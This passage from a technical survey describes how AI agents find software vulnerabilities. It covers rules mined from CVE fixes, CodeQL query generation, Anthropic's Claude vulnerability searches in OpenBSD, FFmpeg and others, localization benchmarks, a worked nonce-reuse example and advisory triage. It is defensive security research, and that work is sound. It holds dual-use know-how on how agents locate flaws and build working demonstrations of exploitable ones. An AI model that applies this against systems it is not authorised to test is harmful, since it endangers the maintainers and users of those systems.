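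The mining began with 19,325 high-severity CVEs published between 2022 and 2026. The system could tie 5,902 of them to an open-source project. For 2,439 of these, the record linked directly to a commit, and the system accepted the linked commit as the fix in 1,944 cases. For the others, an agent searched the project's history around the date of the report and compared likely commits with the CVE description. That recovered another 766 fixes, for a total of 2,710. The system could not confidently identify a fix for the remaining 3,192 vulnerabilities, in some cases because too many changes in the period looked plausible.

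A model then reads each fix with its surrounding code and writes a rule. The rule includes the operation to search for, called the scan anchor, the condition that makes that operation unsafe, and the change that makes it safe. The model can easily choose the wrong anchor. Patches usually repair a flaw by adding something, such as a check or a safer function, so a model that copies the most prominent part of the patch may write a rule that searches for the repair and finds code that is already safe. BUGSTONE-E2E therefore requires every anchor to be an operation that was in the code before the fix, and rejects any anchor that the patch introduced as a safeguard or replacement.

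The system also drops rules that make sense only in the original project, which left 1,757 rules covering 266 CWE classes. Many related classes share the same dangerous operations, so separate rules would have made agents examine the same lines repeatedly. Merging the overlapping rules left 1,033 in 56 families, packaged by family and programming language into 172 sets that an agent can load. Each rule lists the CVE numbers it came from, so a reviewer can check the original evidence.

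One of the Python rules is based on 13 CVEs in different projects and covers the same kind of mistake as the gallery's unquoted file name. If the gallery team ran this rule, it would probably match the shell call inside `run_in_shell`, and the agent would then have to follow the callers to `make_thumbnail`.

### From 173,724 candidates to 62 confirmed findings

BUGSTONE-E2E first uses a parser to list every call in a program that matches an anchor. Common operations such as copying memory can produce tens of thousands of matches in a large codebase, so a second step uses simple code checks to remove those it can show to be safe. Neither step uses a language model. In one measurement on 15 programs, the second step reduced about 745,000 candidates to 293,000.

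The filter for a set of rules may start empty. A model judges a sample of candidates, and an agent looks through the false alarms for harmless patterns that a script can recognise. The script keeps any candidate it can't identify as harmless. In a trial on ten sets of rules, this produced usable filters for seven, which removed 32% of the known false alarms and none of the 165 candidates that the model had marked as buggy or uncertain. But the procedure accepts a filter only if it keeps all of those candidates, so the result is little evidence that the filters would keep real flaws outside the sample. In a later test on the image library Pillow, the filter discarded two known vulnerabilities.

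Each remaining candidate goes to an agent, which decides only whether the code at that location breaks the rule. The agent can read callers, trace data and look for checks, and must return evidence with its verdict. It handles several candidates together only if they match the same rule in the same file. Wu and colleagues avoided giving one agent every match for a rule because it would have to make hundreds of judgements in one long session. Keeping the tasks small also let them use a cheap model, gpt-5-mini, for most of the work and run many agents in parallel.

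Across 14 programs, 173,724 candidates reached this stage, and the agents reported 2,933 findings. Other agents then examined 2,125 of these, trying to reproduce them by running the program in an isolated environment. The results fall into groups with increasingly strict requirements. Runtime evidence requires an observable event at the reported location, such as a crash or a memory-error report. The strictest group, confirmed exploitable, also requires a working demonstration.

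| Program | Candidates | Findings | Examined | Runtime evidence | Confirmed exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD (operating system) | 76,843 | 2,189 | 1,485 | 459 | 16 |
| PyTorch (machine learning) | 38,605 | 295 | 195 | 95 | 27 |
| OpenSSL (cryptography) | 20,357 | 20 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| ImageMagick (image tools) | 5,161 | 162 | 162 | 4 | 2 |
| Guava (Java library) | 3,843 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
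| OpenSSH (remote login) | 3,441 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All 14 programs | 173,724 | 2,933 | 2,125 | 644 | 62 |

The agents tried to reproduce 2,125 findings that had already passed a careful reading of the code. They rejected 1,099, more than half, as not a bug or not exploitable. For another 382, they had an argument from the code but observed nothing when they ran the program. The other 644 had runtime evidence. A list of findings based on reading alone is therefore likely to include many that are wrong.

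The agents did not test the other 808 findings (704 in FreeBSD, 100 in PyTorch and 4 in OpenSSL) because Wu and colleagues had not used enough computing time to finish. Testing is slow because running a program takes much longer than reading it, and the system tests one finding at a time, restoring the environment after each so that one test can't affect the next. In FreeBSD, 31% of the examined findings produced runtime evidence. At that rate, the untested FreeBSD findings would add about 220 more, assuming the team didn't test the most promising ones first.

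The last stage drafts a patch for a finding, then checks that the demonstration fails with the patch in place and works again after the system removes it. This guards against a patch that merely breaks the program. All 23 patches in the trial passed, with a median of eight changed lines. However, 12 of them were for two practice programs, and the results come from the agents' own record of the tests, which the team did not rerun.

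### Agents that write queries for static analysers

BUGSTONE-E2E calls a model for every candidate that passes the filter. A model can instead write a query for a static analyser, which can then run the query on any number of programs without further model calls. Repeated runs on the same program give the same result.

*QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns past fixes into queries for CodeQL, an analyser that treats a program as a database to search. An agent drafts a query from a CVE description and its fix, and a validator runs it on the code before and after the fix. To pass, the query must raise an alarm whose path goes through the lines the fix changed when run on the old code, and no such alarm when run on the fixed code. For example, if the fix turned off a risky feature of an XML parser, the query must treat that setting as safe, or it will still raise the alarm on the fixed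 code. If the query fails, the agent gets the results and tries again, up to ten times.

With Claude Sonnet 4, QLCoder succeeded on 94 of 176 Java CVEs (53%), and each query took about an hour and cost $2.90 on average. On the 130 CVEs that could be compared, its queries detected 80% of the flaws, against 20% for CodeQL's own queries. However, CodeQL's queries are general ones for a whole weakness class, whereas QLCoder had seen the fix for each flaw before writing a query for it. A query tied to one project's function names could pass this test and match nothing elsewhere, so the test shows that a query captures a fix but not that it will find variants. The paper has much less evidence for reuse, since it describes only one query that was run on other projects and led to reports of two unknown bugs.

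Other systems look more directly for patterns that carry over to other code. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) describes MoCQ, which learns patterns from examples. It found 46 patterns that experts had missed and 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Antiproof refines its detectors against a collection of past vulnerabilities until they catch every one with few false alarms, and uses agents and automatic tests to reject detectors that fit only one CVE or project. Like BUGSTONE-E2E, it accepts extra candidates at first, then runs the program to remove them. Across 50 widely used systems, it produced 510 working demonstrations of vulnerabilities. Shakevsky and colleagues had time to review only 100 findings by hand and have received 12 CVE numbers so far.

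An agent can also write queries without a past fix to work from. In *QRS* (2026), one agent surveys a Python package, forms hypotheses about what could be wrong and writes a CodeQL query for each. Another traces the results through the code, and a final agent judges the evidence without seeing the earlier discussion, so that it doesn't inherit the others' mistakes. On the 100 most downloaded Python packages, QRS identified 39 vulnerabilities of medium or high severity. Five received new CVE numbers, five led to changes in documentation, and other researchers had independently found the remaining 29. That overlap suggests that the findings were real, but also that other methods could find most of them. Because QRS chooses its own hypotheses, it isn't limited to mistakes that somebody has fixed before, but it also lacks the definite starting point that a fix provides.

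### Mistakes with no operation to search for

An anchor-based search can find only mistakes that appear at or near a particular operation, such as a copy, a shell call or a function whose result needs checking. Wu and colleagues exclude one-off design flaws, configuration errors and problems that a reader can recognise only from the whole program. Race conditions, where the outcome depends on which of two actions happens first, and flaws in the state of a protocol may also have no matching rule.

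The gallery's restarting counter is one of these flaws, because there is no faulty call to list. IBM's team compared several agent systems on the cryptographic library wolfSSL, and none of them found a flaw of this type.

Even when a mistake suits this method, the search can miss it if the program performs the operation in an unfamiliar way. A rule that looks for the standard copying function won't match a loop that copies one byte at a time, or a project's own copying function. Running the agents again won't help, because they never receive the code.

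Detectors can still find some mistakes that involve two places in the code. Antiproof has a detector based on a flaw in Git, the version-control system, where one function writes a settings file and another reads it, but the two treat certain special characters differently. The detector connects the functions by adding the shared file to its map of the program, then checks whether they handle those characters the same way. A similar detector might connect the gallery's counter to its session key, but somebody would first have to recognise that the relationship is worth checking.

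### The missing length check, found from its fix

The gallery's decoder suits this method because the commit that repaired `read_caption` shows both the mistake and the repair. An agent given that commit first checks the repair. The new line rejects captions longer than the 256-byte buffer but accepts one of exactly 256 bytes. That would still be a mistake if later code added a zero byte to mark the end of the text, since the buffer would have no room for it. Suppose the agent reads on and sees that the function stores the length separately and adds no zero byte, so the fix is complete.

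The agent then has to state the unsafe condition, which is that code copies data from an image file into a fixed-size buffer, the file determines how much is copied, and nothing guarantees that the data will fit. "`read_caption` lacks a length check" is too narrow, because it describes only the function that a developer has already repaired. The anchor for the search is `memcpy`, which was there before the fix, whereas a search for `length > sizeof buffer` would find the repair. A rule that every `memcpy` is dangerous would be too broad, because it would flag every such call in the decoder.

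Suppose the decoder calls `memcpy` in five functions. The agent opens each one and follows the length back to where it comes from.

| Function | What the agent finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `read_caption` | The fix rejects text that is too long | Already repaired |
| `read_keywords` | The length comes from the image file and no caller checks it | Report |
| `read_orientation` | The code always copies two bytes into a two-byte space | Dismiss |
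| `read_colour_profile` | The code reserves as many bytes as it is about to copy | Dismiss |
| `read_camera_name` | The only caller rejects names longer than the buffer | Dismiss, and record why |

A simple filter could have removed `read_orientation`, because it copies a constant amount. A poorly designed filter might also skip any function that compares `length` with something before copying. If `read_keywords` had rejected empty text, that filter would have missed the real flaw, because a check for zero doesn't set an upper limit. `read_camera_name`, like `make_cover`, is safe only because of code elsewhere, so the agent records which check protects it.

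To test the finding, the agent builds its own copy of the decoder with AddressSanitizer and uses it to open an ordinary photograph with 300 characters of keywords. AddressSanitizer stops the program at the `memcpy` in `read_keywords` and reports a write past the end of the buffer. The agent then tries a 300-character caption, which the decoder correctly rejects, so long text alone doesn't trigger the error.

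Adding the same line to `read_keywords` fixes this flaw. A better repair is to have all the decoder's functions copy data through one shared routine that checks the length first, so the next developer can't forget the check. The team can then add a rule that flags any direct call to `memcpy` in the decoder and run it on every new commit.

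## Searching for flaws that no known pattern describes

An agent looking for a flaw like the gallery's restarting counter has no past fix to start from, so it has to work out what the code is supposed to guarantee and then look for a way to break that guarantee. People often call flaws found this way novel, but they mean several different things by the word.

### What "novel" can mean

Most novel vulnerabilities are new instances of a known weakness class. The catalogue already describes the mistake, but nobody had noticed it in that program. The flaw in `read_keywords` was novel in this sense until someone found it. Less often, researchers find a new chain, in which several familiar mistakes that may be harmless separately combine into a vulnerability. New weakness classes and new techniques, which no catalogue entry covers, are the rarest.

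There are no good figures for how common each kind is, but public records fit CSET's claim that most new flaws repeat known patterns, since hundreds of thousands of CVEs share fewer than a thousand catalogued weaknesses. CSET thinks this suits language models, which generalise from what they have read. Chains are harder to count, because the CVE Program may record a whole chain as one vulnerability.

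The flaws that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described in detail in early 2026 were all new instances or new chains, while OpenAI has reported new techniques from a run on the Linux kernel. The restarting counter is also a new instance, of the class CWE-323, which covers encryption that reuses a nonce (a value meant to be used once) with the same key. The class is well known, but the code that causes the problem looks different in every program.

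### From what outsiders can reach to a broken rule

The search usually starts with the attack surface, which is every place where someone the program shouldn't trust can send it data or make it act. In the gallery, a stranger can reach the login page, an account holder can upload photos and archives, a friend can open a shared album, and a phone can resume a session. The code that encrypts messages belongs on the list too, because an eavesdropper can record traffic without sending anything.

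A large project has too many files to study equally. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the model first scores each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet or authenticates users gets 5. The gallery's files might come out like this:

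| File | What an outsider can do there | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `decoder.c` | Supply any bytes as an image | 5 |
| `sessions.py` | Log in or resume a session | 5 |
| `uploads.py` | Choose file names and contents | 5 |
| `messages.py` | Record the encrypted output | 4 |
| `albums.py` | Name, open and share albums | 4 |
| `colours.py` | Nothing, as it holds only constants | 1 |

The scores set the order of work. They are guesses, so a low score shouldn't exclude a file for good.

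For each part of the code, the agent then writes down the rules that the code assumes. Some are stated in comments or in a library's documentation, and others are implied, for example by a check that appears in nine functions but not in the tenth. *DREA* describes a Python project in which a method for publishing drafts checked whether the user had permission to publish, but not whether that permission covered the draft in question. The fix tied the check to the draft. No single line of the old code was dangerous, and finding the mistake required knowing who was supposed to publish what.

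Next, the agent looks for an input or a sequence of actions that breaks a rule. It can try a value larger than the developers expected, the same request twice, two requests at once, or a request that arrives after an earlier one failed. It tests the idea on a private copy of the program. If the test fails, the agent finds out why, because the reason is often a check it hadn't noticed, which may have its own gap.

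### A hundred runs over the same code

In May 2025, a search like this still relied heavily on repeated runs. Sean Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes an experiment on ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan had found a use-after-free flaw in ksmbd's login code by hand and wanted to see whether o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, would find it too.

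Heelan gave the model no tools. Each run was a single request containing the code, a short explanation of ksmbd and who might attack it, and an instruction to look for use-after-free flaws. He also urged the model to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He chose the code by a method that a program could repeat, taking the function that handles a login request and every function it calls, three levels deep, and adding the code that receives requests and closes connections. The total was about 3,300 lines. In a second experiment, he included the handlers for every type of request, about 12,000 lines in all.

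| Result per 100 runs | 3,300 lines | 12,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Found the known flaw | 8 | 1 |
| Reported no bug | 66 | Not reported |
| False alarms | 28 | Not reported |

The three figures for the smaller set add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off. On the same code, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

At these rates, extra code greatly increases the number of runs needed. If each run has an 8% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − 0.92ⁿ, which passes one half at nine runs. At 1%, it takes 69 runs. Nine runs on the smaller set would also produce two or three false alarms for someone to read.

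With the larger set, one report described a different, previously unknown use-after-free in the code that logs a user out. Two connections can share a session, and when one logs out, the server frees the user's record while the other may still be using it. From the report, Heelan also learned that his proposed fix for the original flaw was incomplete because it ignored shared sessions. He estimated the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

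### Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic tested a model that could check its own ideas. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.6 in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest versions of open-source projects, ordinary command-line utilities, Python, debuggers and fuzzers. They gave it no special harness and no instructions on using the security tools, because they wanted to measure what the model could do by itself.

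The team reported finding and validating more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities. It looked for memory corruption because crashes and memory-error detectors make such flaws easy to confirm. Many crashes don't matter much for security, so Claude then criticised the results, merged duplicates and ranked what remained. Anthropic's researchers checked each of the early findings and wrote the patches by hand, and outside researchers joined as the number of findings grew.

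That process guards carefully against false reports, but the total is hard to interpret. Carlini and colleagues gave no count of runs or rejected candidates, so readers can't calculate a hit rate. The total also covers only flaws that a detector can confirm, which excludes any like the restarting counter.

They described three of the findings, which came about in quite different ways.

Claude first fuzzed Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files, and then read its code, but found no vulnerabilities. It then read the project's commit history, noticed a change that had fixed a security problem, and looked for other callers of the function involved. One of them lacked the protection the fix had added, and Claude wrote a file that made the program crash.

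In OpenSC, which handles smart-card data, fuzzing and manual reading failed again. Claude then searched for function calls that often cause trouble and found several consecutive calls to `strcat`, a C function that appends one piece of text to another without checking that the result fits. Existing fuzzers had rarely tested that line because an input must meet many conditions to reach it.

CGIF writes GIF images. Its developers sized a buffer on the assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original, which is nearly always true. GIF uses the LZW algorithm, which builds a table of sequences it has already processed and replaces later occurrences with short codes. When this fixed-size table fills up, the algorithm adds a "clear" code to the output and starts a new table. Claude worked out that filling the table could therefore make the compressed data longer than the original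 and overflow the buffer. The team notes that a fuzzer could run every line and branch of CGIF without triggering the overflow, because it needs one particular sequence of operations.

Claude found the Ghostscript flaw through variant analysis. In OpenSC, a risky function name led Claude to the right place, but it still had to work out that the text could outgrow the buffer. Only the CGIF flaw clearly depended on understanding something that neither a past fix nor a list of dangerous calls would have pointed to, and it was still an ordinary buffer overflow. Anthropic chose these three examples because it thought they showed the model's advantages, so that kind of reasoning probably mattered in fewer than one in three of the other 500 flaws.

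In *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, Malcolm (2026) traced the fixes for the three examples on 20 February. All three fixes existed, but only the one for CGIF had appeared in a release, and none of the flaws seemed to have a CVE number. Malcolm wondered whether the maintainers thought the flaws less significant than Anthropic did. The flaws may also have lacked CVE numbers because nobody had requested them.

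### One agent for each file

Anthropic's April account of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to selected partners, describes the search in much more detail. The team put the project and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. The prompt was a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." A typical agent read the code, formed a hypothesis, ran the program to test it, and repeated this with debuggers or extra logging where needed. It finished by either reporting a bug with a demonstration or stating that it had found none.

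The team ran many copies of the agent in parallel, starting with the files scored 5. Each agent focused on a different file, since otherwise hundreds of them might have found the same bug. Another agent then checked whether each report was "real and interesting", which removed reports that were technically correct but concerned rare situations affecting hardly anyone.

The arrangement is simple, which fits the finding in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* that specialised systems sometimes did worse than general agents using the same model, possibly because their fixed steps constrained the model too much. One specialised system used the model mainly to extract paths through the code and then applied fixed logic, so any mistake in a path carried over into the verdict.

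The best example of a new chain comes from the operating system OpenBSD. Computers on the internet number the data they send so that the receiver can report which parts have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps, and a flaw in how it updated that list had existed for 27 years. It combined three mistakes:

- The code checked the end of each range that the other computer reported but not its start. This was normally harmless.
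- If one report both removed the only gap in the list and added a new one, the code wrote through a pointer that no longer pointed to anything. This seemed impossible, because the start of the range would have to be both below one number and above a higher one.
- OpenBSD compared these 32-bit numbers by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign of the result. That works only if they are less than 2³¹ apart, and because of the missing check nothing guaranteed that they were.

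When the start value was far enough away, both comparisons came out true and the machine crashed. Missing range checks, invalid pointers and arithmetic overflows are all long-known types of flaw. The discovery was that the overflow made an apparently impossible condition possible.

FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed heavily, had a flaw in how it tracked the slices of a video frame. A table recorded which slice each block of pixels belonged to, using 16-bit numbers, and the value 65,535 meant "no slice yet". The slice counter was not limited to 16 bits. Ordinary video uses a handful of slices per frame, but a frame with enough of them would contain a real slice numbered 65,535, and the decoder would treat an empty position as part of it. The underlying mistake dated from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the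 vulnerability critical.

The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but the team points out that nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

The biggest change since Heelan's experiment is that an agent can discard its own bad ideas before a person sees them. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all of them turned out to be real. Newer models also find more with the same procedure. In one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest of five severity categories, while Mythos Preview produced 595. Finding a particular subtle flaw still takes many attempts,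 as it did with o3.

Anthropic also claimed thousands more high-severity and critical vulnerabilities. Professional reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. This supports the ratings, but readers couldn't check most of the claimed vulnerabilities at the time because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of them. Anthropic published hashes of its unpublished reports, which are short fingerprints that let people verify later that it already had them.

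Most of the described flaws involve memory. However, Carlini and colleagues say the model also found many logic flaws, including ways to log in without a password, and weaknesses in cryptography libraries that could let an attacker decrypt messages. They also say it can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does, for instance by recognising that a login function should admit only authorised users. These claims are the most relevant to flaws like the restarting counter, but almost all the supporting details were still secret at publication.

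### Finding the place and judging the code

An agent can miss a flaw because it never looks at the flawed code, or because it looks and doesn't recognise the problem. These failures have different remedies, so it is useful to test the two abilities separately.

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models find where a vulnerability is in a project's code. It used 500 real vulnerabilities from 290 projects. For each one, the model received the whole project as it was just before the fix, with a general description of the weakness class. The model could list, search and read files but not run anything, and it had to name the files containing the flaw. The correct answer was the set of source files that the fix changed.

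The best of the 27 models scored an average F1 of 0.229. If a fix changed three files, the median in this collection, an agent that named one of them and nothing else would score 0.5. For 38.4% of the vulnerabilities, no model named a correct file. Models that did well on the unfixed code could also still name files after the fix had removed the flaw.

The test has limits. Each model could run only 15 commands, far fewer than an agent in Anthropic's searches might use, and a fix can change files that aren't themselves faulty. The test was also easier than an open-ended search in one way, because the models knew which weakness to look for.

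Semgrep, which sells a static analyser, tested both abilities on two of the Mythos flaws. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models received either the whole source file or only the function containing the flaw, with eight runs for each. The other flaw was a buffer overflow in FreeBSD's network file system. These are the results for the three general-purpose commercial models, counting runs in which the main finding was the real flaw, at least in part:

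| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Opus 4.6 explained all three parts of the chain in only one run, even when it had just the OpenBSD function to read. With the whole FreeBSD file, it reached the right function in seven runs, but reported a different bug first. The whole-file results don't rule out that these models could have found the flaws, because Semgrep used a simple prompt and eight attempts, while Anthropic's agents could run the software and had about a thousand attempts at OpenBSD.

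*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort, 2026) went further by testing small, cheap models. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a system for finding vulnerabilities and argues that such systems matter more than the model inside them. All eight models he tested recognised the FreeBSD overflow when he gave them the function and some background about it. On OpenBSD, a model with 5.1 billion active parameters recovered the whole chain, but another model declared the code safe.

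After a reader's challenge, Fort repeated the FreeBSD test on both the vulnerable and repaired versions of the function, running six of the models three times on each. All six found the flaw in the vulnerable version in all three runs. On the repaired version, three of them still reported a vulnerability every time, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run. Cichoń and Dmitruk found the same over-flagging in leading models.

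These results support part of Fort's argument. Cheap models can do much of the analysis once the search has been narrowed to the right function, and the narrowing is the hard part. But a system that picks out promising functions will also pick out many harmless ones, so models that can't recognize safe code will overwhelm reviewers with false reports. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that searches whole codebases with small models, and the company reports that the scanner found new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. That shows the approach can work, but not how many false reports it produces for each real bug.

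### Do the models reason or match patterns?

A model's training data may describe a famous flaw, so a model that appears to discover the flaw may be reproducing that description. Anthropic cites this as a reason for testing on zero-days, which can't have been in the training data. Even then, a model may flag code because it resembles other vulnerable code.

In his article, Fort tested this by showing more than 25 models a short Java program that looks like a textbook SQL injection. The program puts a user's text in a list, removes another item, and builds a database query from the list, but the query uses a fixed word, never the user's text. Many large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, got this wrong, while some much smaller ones got it right. The models that got it wrong were apparently responding to how the code looks, but a single example that is probably in many models' training data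 is weak evidence.

*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) tested models after further training on examples of vulnerable code. The models did well at telling vulnerable functions from unrelated ones, but they raised many false alarms on repaired functions and got worse when the researchers rewrote code without changing its behaviour. Models trained to write out their reasoning seemed less dependent on surface differences, but this may be partly because they flagged fewer flaws overall.

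A model can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to judge 114 vulnerabilities and their fixes and to name the root cause. The reasoning was wrong in 30.3% of the correct verdicts. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a harmless call and described the faulty one as good practice. A developer who followed that report would have repaired the wrong line. The ten models include several from 2024 and none from 2026, so the figure may not hold for current models.

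GPT-5 made the comparisons in that study, and a manual check of 400 samples found that it was usually right. But it compared only the stated root cause with the known one and didn't check every step of the reasoning. Such a comparison can't show whether an explanation describes how the model being evaluated reached its verdict, because the explanation is itself generated text.

In one of Semgrep's runs, DeepSeek R1 mentioned all three parts of the OpenBSD chain but still concluded that the code was safe.

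A prediction is better evidence than an explanation. If an agent claims that a file overflows a buffer because it fills a table, a file that fills the table should cause the error, and a similar file that stops just short of filling it should not. The agent's account of CGIF led to a prediction of this kind, and the demonstration worked. A successful test shows that the claim about the program is right, which is what the maintainer needs to know, though it can't show what happened inside the model.

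### The restarting counter, found from the rule it breaks

CSET counts flaws that involve many changes of state across several components among the hardest to find automatically, and the restarting counter is one of these. The two relevant functions are in different files:

```python
# messages.py
def send_message(session, text):
    session.counter += 1
    send(encrypt(session.key, session.counter, text))

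# sessions.py
def resume_session(session_id):
    saved = load_session(session_id)
    return Session(key=saved.key, counter=0)
```

The map of the attack surface leads to both files, since anyone on the same network can record messages and a dropped connection is enough to make a phone resume a session. Each file looks normal on its own, so the agent needs to be free to open both. A harness could also assign one agent to all the code that reads or changes the session key and counter, whichever files it is in.

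The rule against repeating a counter value under one key comes from the cipher's documentation, and the reason for it is simple. A cipher of this kind uses the key and counter to produce a stream of bits, and combines it with the message by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If two messages *P₁* and *P₂* have the same key and counter, they get the same stream *K*:

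C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K, so C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

XORing two messages encrypted with the same stream *K* cancels the stream out. For example, if *K* is 0110, the messages 1010 and 1001 encrypt to 1100 and 1111. XORing those gives 0011, the same result as XORing the original messages. An eavesdropper without the key can therefore see where the messages differ, and can work out one message if they know the other.

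With the rule written down, the agent looks for a sequence that breaks it. It may first suspect that the server could send two messages at the same moment and give both the same number. Suppose it tests this with many simultaneous messages and finds no repeats, because a lock in the calling code lets only one message through at a time. The agent records that result and turns to the other places that set the counter or the key. There are two, login and resumption. Login creates a new key, so starting from zero is safe. Resumption doesn't:

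| Event | Key | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| The phone logs in | A | 0 |
| The server sends two messages | A | 1, 2 |
| The connection drops and the phone resumes | A | 0 |
| The server sends another message | A | 1, for the second time |

To confirm this, the agent needs a check specific to the rule. In its own copy of the server, it can wrap `encrypt` to record a fingerprint of the key together with the counter on each call, and to raise an error if the same pair appears twice. It then connects a test phone, sends two messages, drops the connection, resumes and sends another. The check fails on the third message. As a control, the agent logs out and back in instead of resuming, and the check passes because the key is new. The check works as an oracle if the agent has understood the cipher's rule correctly, because the result doesn't depend on the model's opinion.

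Even so, an agent could easily miss the flaw. Every system in IBM's wolfSSL comparison missed a similar one. Explicitly asking the agent for the rules that each cipher depends on should make it more likely to find the flaw, since it then has something definite to check.

One possible repair is to save and restore the counter along with the key, but this fails if the server crashes before saving the latest value or an administrator restores an old backup. Creating a new key each time a phone resumes is safer, because the counter can then start from zero without repeating a key-counter pair. The team can keep the check on `encrypt` in its automatic tests, so that a later change to the session code that breaks the rule will fail the tests before release.

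## Using threat intelligence to decide what to look for

A published advisory already describes the flaw in the gallery's bundled archive library, so the team only has to notice that it applies to its own server. Threat intelligence helps with that. It can also show which known flaws attackers are likely to use, reveal a security fix that a maintainer published without an advisory, and supply clues for finding a flaw that only attackers know about. These four jobs need different inputs and fail in different ways, so a harness should run them as separate procedures, though errors and delays in a feed affect all of them.

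### Matching advisories to installed components

To check whether an advisory applies to its software, a team needs an inventory of everything the software contains, often called a software bill of materials. Comparing the inventory's version numbers with the advisory's doesn't require a language model. Building the inventory is harder, because developers copy libraries into their own source code, rename the folders and delete the files that state the version. An agent can read such a copy, compare it with the library's public history and work out which release it came from.

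Searching by product name can also miss vulnerabilities. In the record for CVE-2025-6965, a memory error in SQLite, Google, which assigned the number, listed only SQLite before version 3.50.2 as affected (MITRE, 2025). Siemens has since added a section listing versions of two of its own products. A search for a supplier's name won't find the record until the supplier adds such a section.

A version number in the affected range doesn't prove that a copy of the software is vulnerable. Maintainers often backport a fix, which means applying it to an older series of releases for users who can't upgrade to the newest one. An agent can check the copy for the lines that the fix changed. The copy is vulnerable if it still has the old lines and fixed if it has the new ones. If it has neither, a developer has probably changed the code, and the agent has to read the function to decide whether the flaw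 is still there.

The last check is whether the program uses the affected code. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) recommends monitoring which libraries run in production, because a bill of materials lists everything in the package, whether or not the program loads it. Updating an unused library is less urgent, but the team should still do it because a later change to the program may start using it.

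### Ranking matches by the likelihood of an attack

A team that runs many programs may get hundreds of matches a month. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) can help it estimate how many of them matter. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google counted 5,045 vulnerabilities disclosed in January and 10,740 in August, and saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of those disclosed during the year, or about one in 431.

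A filter that flags 90% of the flaws that attackers exploit and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would be good by most standards. The table applies such a filter to every disclosure in each month, using the yearly rate for both.

| | January | August |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures | 5,045 | 10,740 |
| Exploited, at 0.23% | 12 | 25 |
| Exploited flaws the filter flags | 10 | 22 |
| Other flaws the filter flags | 252 | 536 |
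| Share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit | 4% | 4% |

The share in the last row is the filter's precision. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of exploited flaws the filter catches and *f* the share of other flaws it wrongly flags, then:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Because *b* is so small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. To make half of the alerts worth acting on, the team would have to cut *f* from 5% to about 0.2%. The doubling of disclosures doesn't change the precision, but it doubles the number of useless alerts somebody has to read.

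The 0.23% will rise as attackers exploit more of the older flaws, since those disclosed in August had been public for a few weeks at most. The figure also includes only attacks that Google saw.

Severity ratings are of limited help in predicting which flaws attackers will exploit. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026) reported that Google rated 131 of January's flaws as high-risk and 350 of August's. If the monthly number rose steadily, the total for those eight months was about 1,900. Google saw attackers exploit 75 flaws with that rating in the same period, which suggests a rate of around 4%. That is far above the average, but it still leaves about 24 unexploited flaws for each exploited one.

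A match in CISA's KEV catalogue should go to the top of the list. But the catalogue only includes vulnerabilities that attackers are already known to have exploited, so a team that relies on it alone will always act after the first victims have been attacked.

EPSS covers the flaws that aren't in KEV yet. Suppose a team has 400 matches and one is in KEV. EPSS gives nine of the others a 5% chance each of being exploited in the next 30 days, and the remaining 390 a 0.05% chance each. The expected number of exploited flaws is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 for the nine and 390 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.2 for the 390. By handling ten alerts first, the team addresses the flaw already under attack and about 70% of the remaining expected exploitation. The other 390 can wait for the normal update cycle.

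Czarniak suggests a score from 0 to 100 that also takes the team's own installation into account:

score = 0.2 × severity + 0.4 × asset + 0.4 × threat

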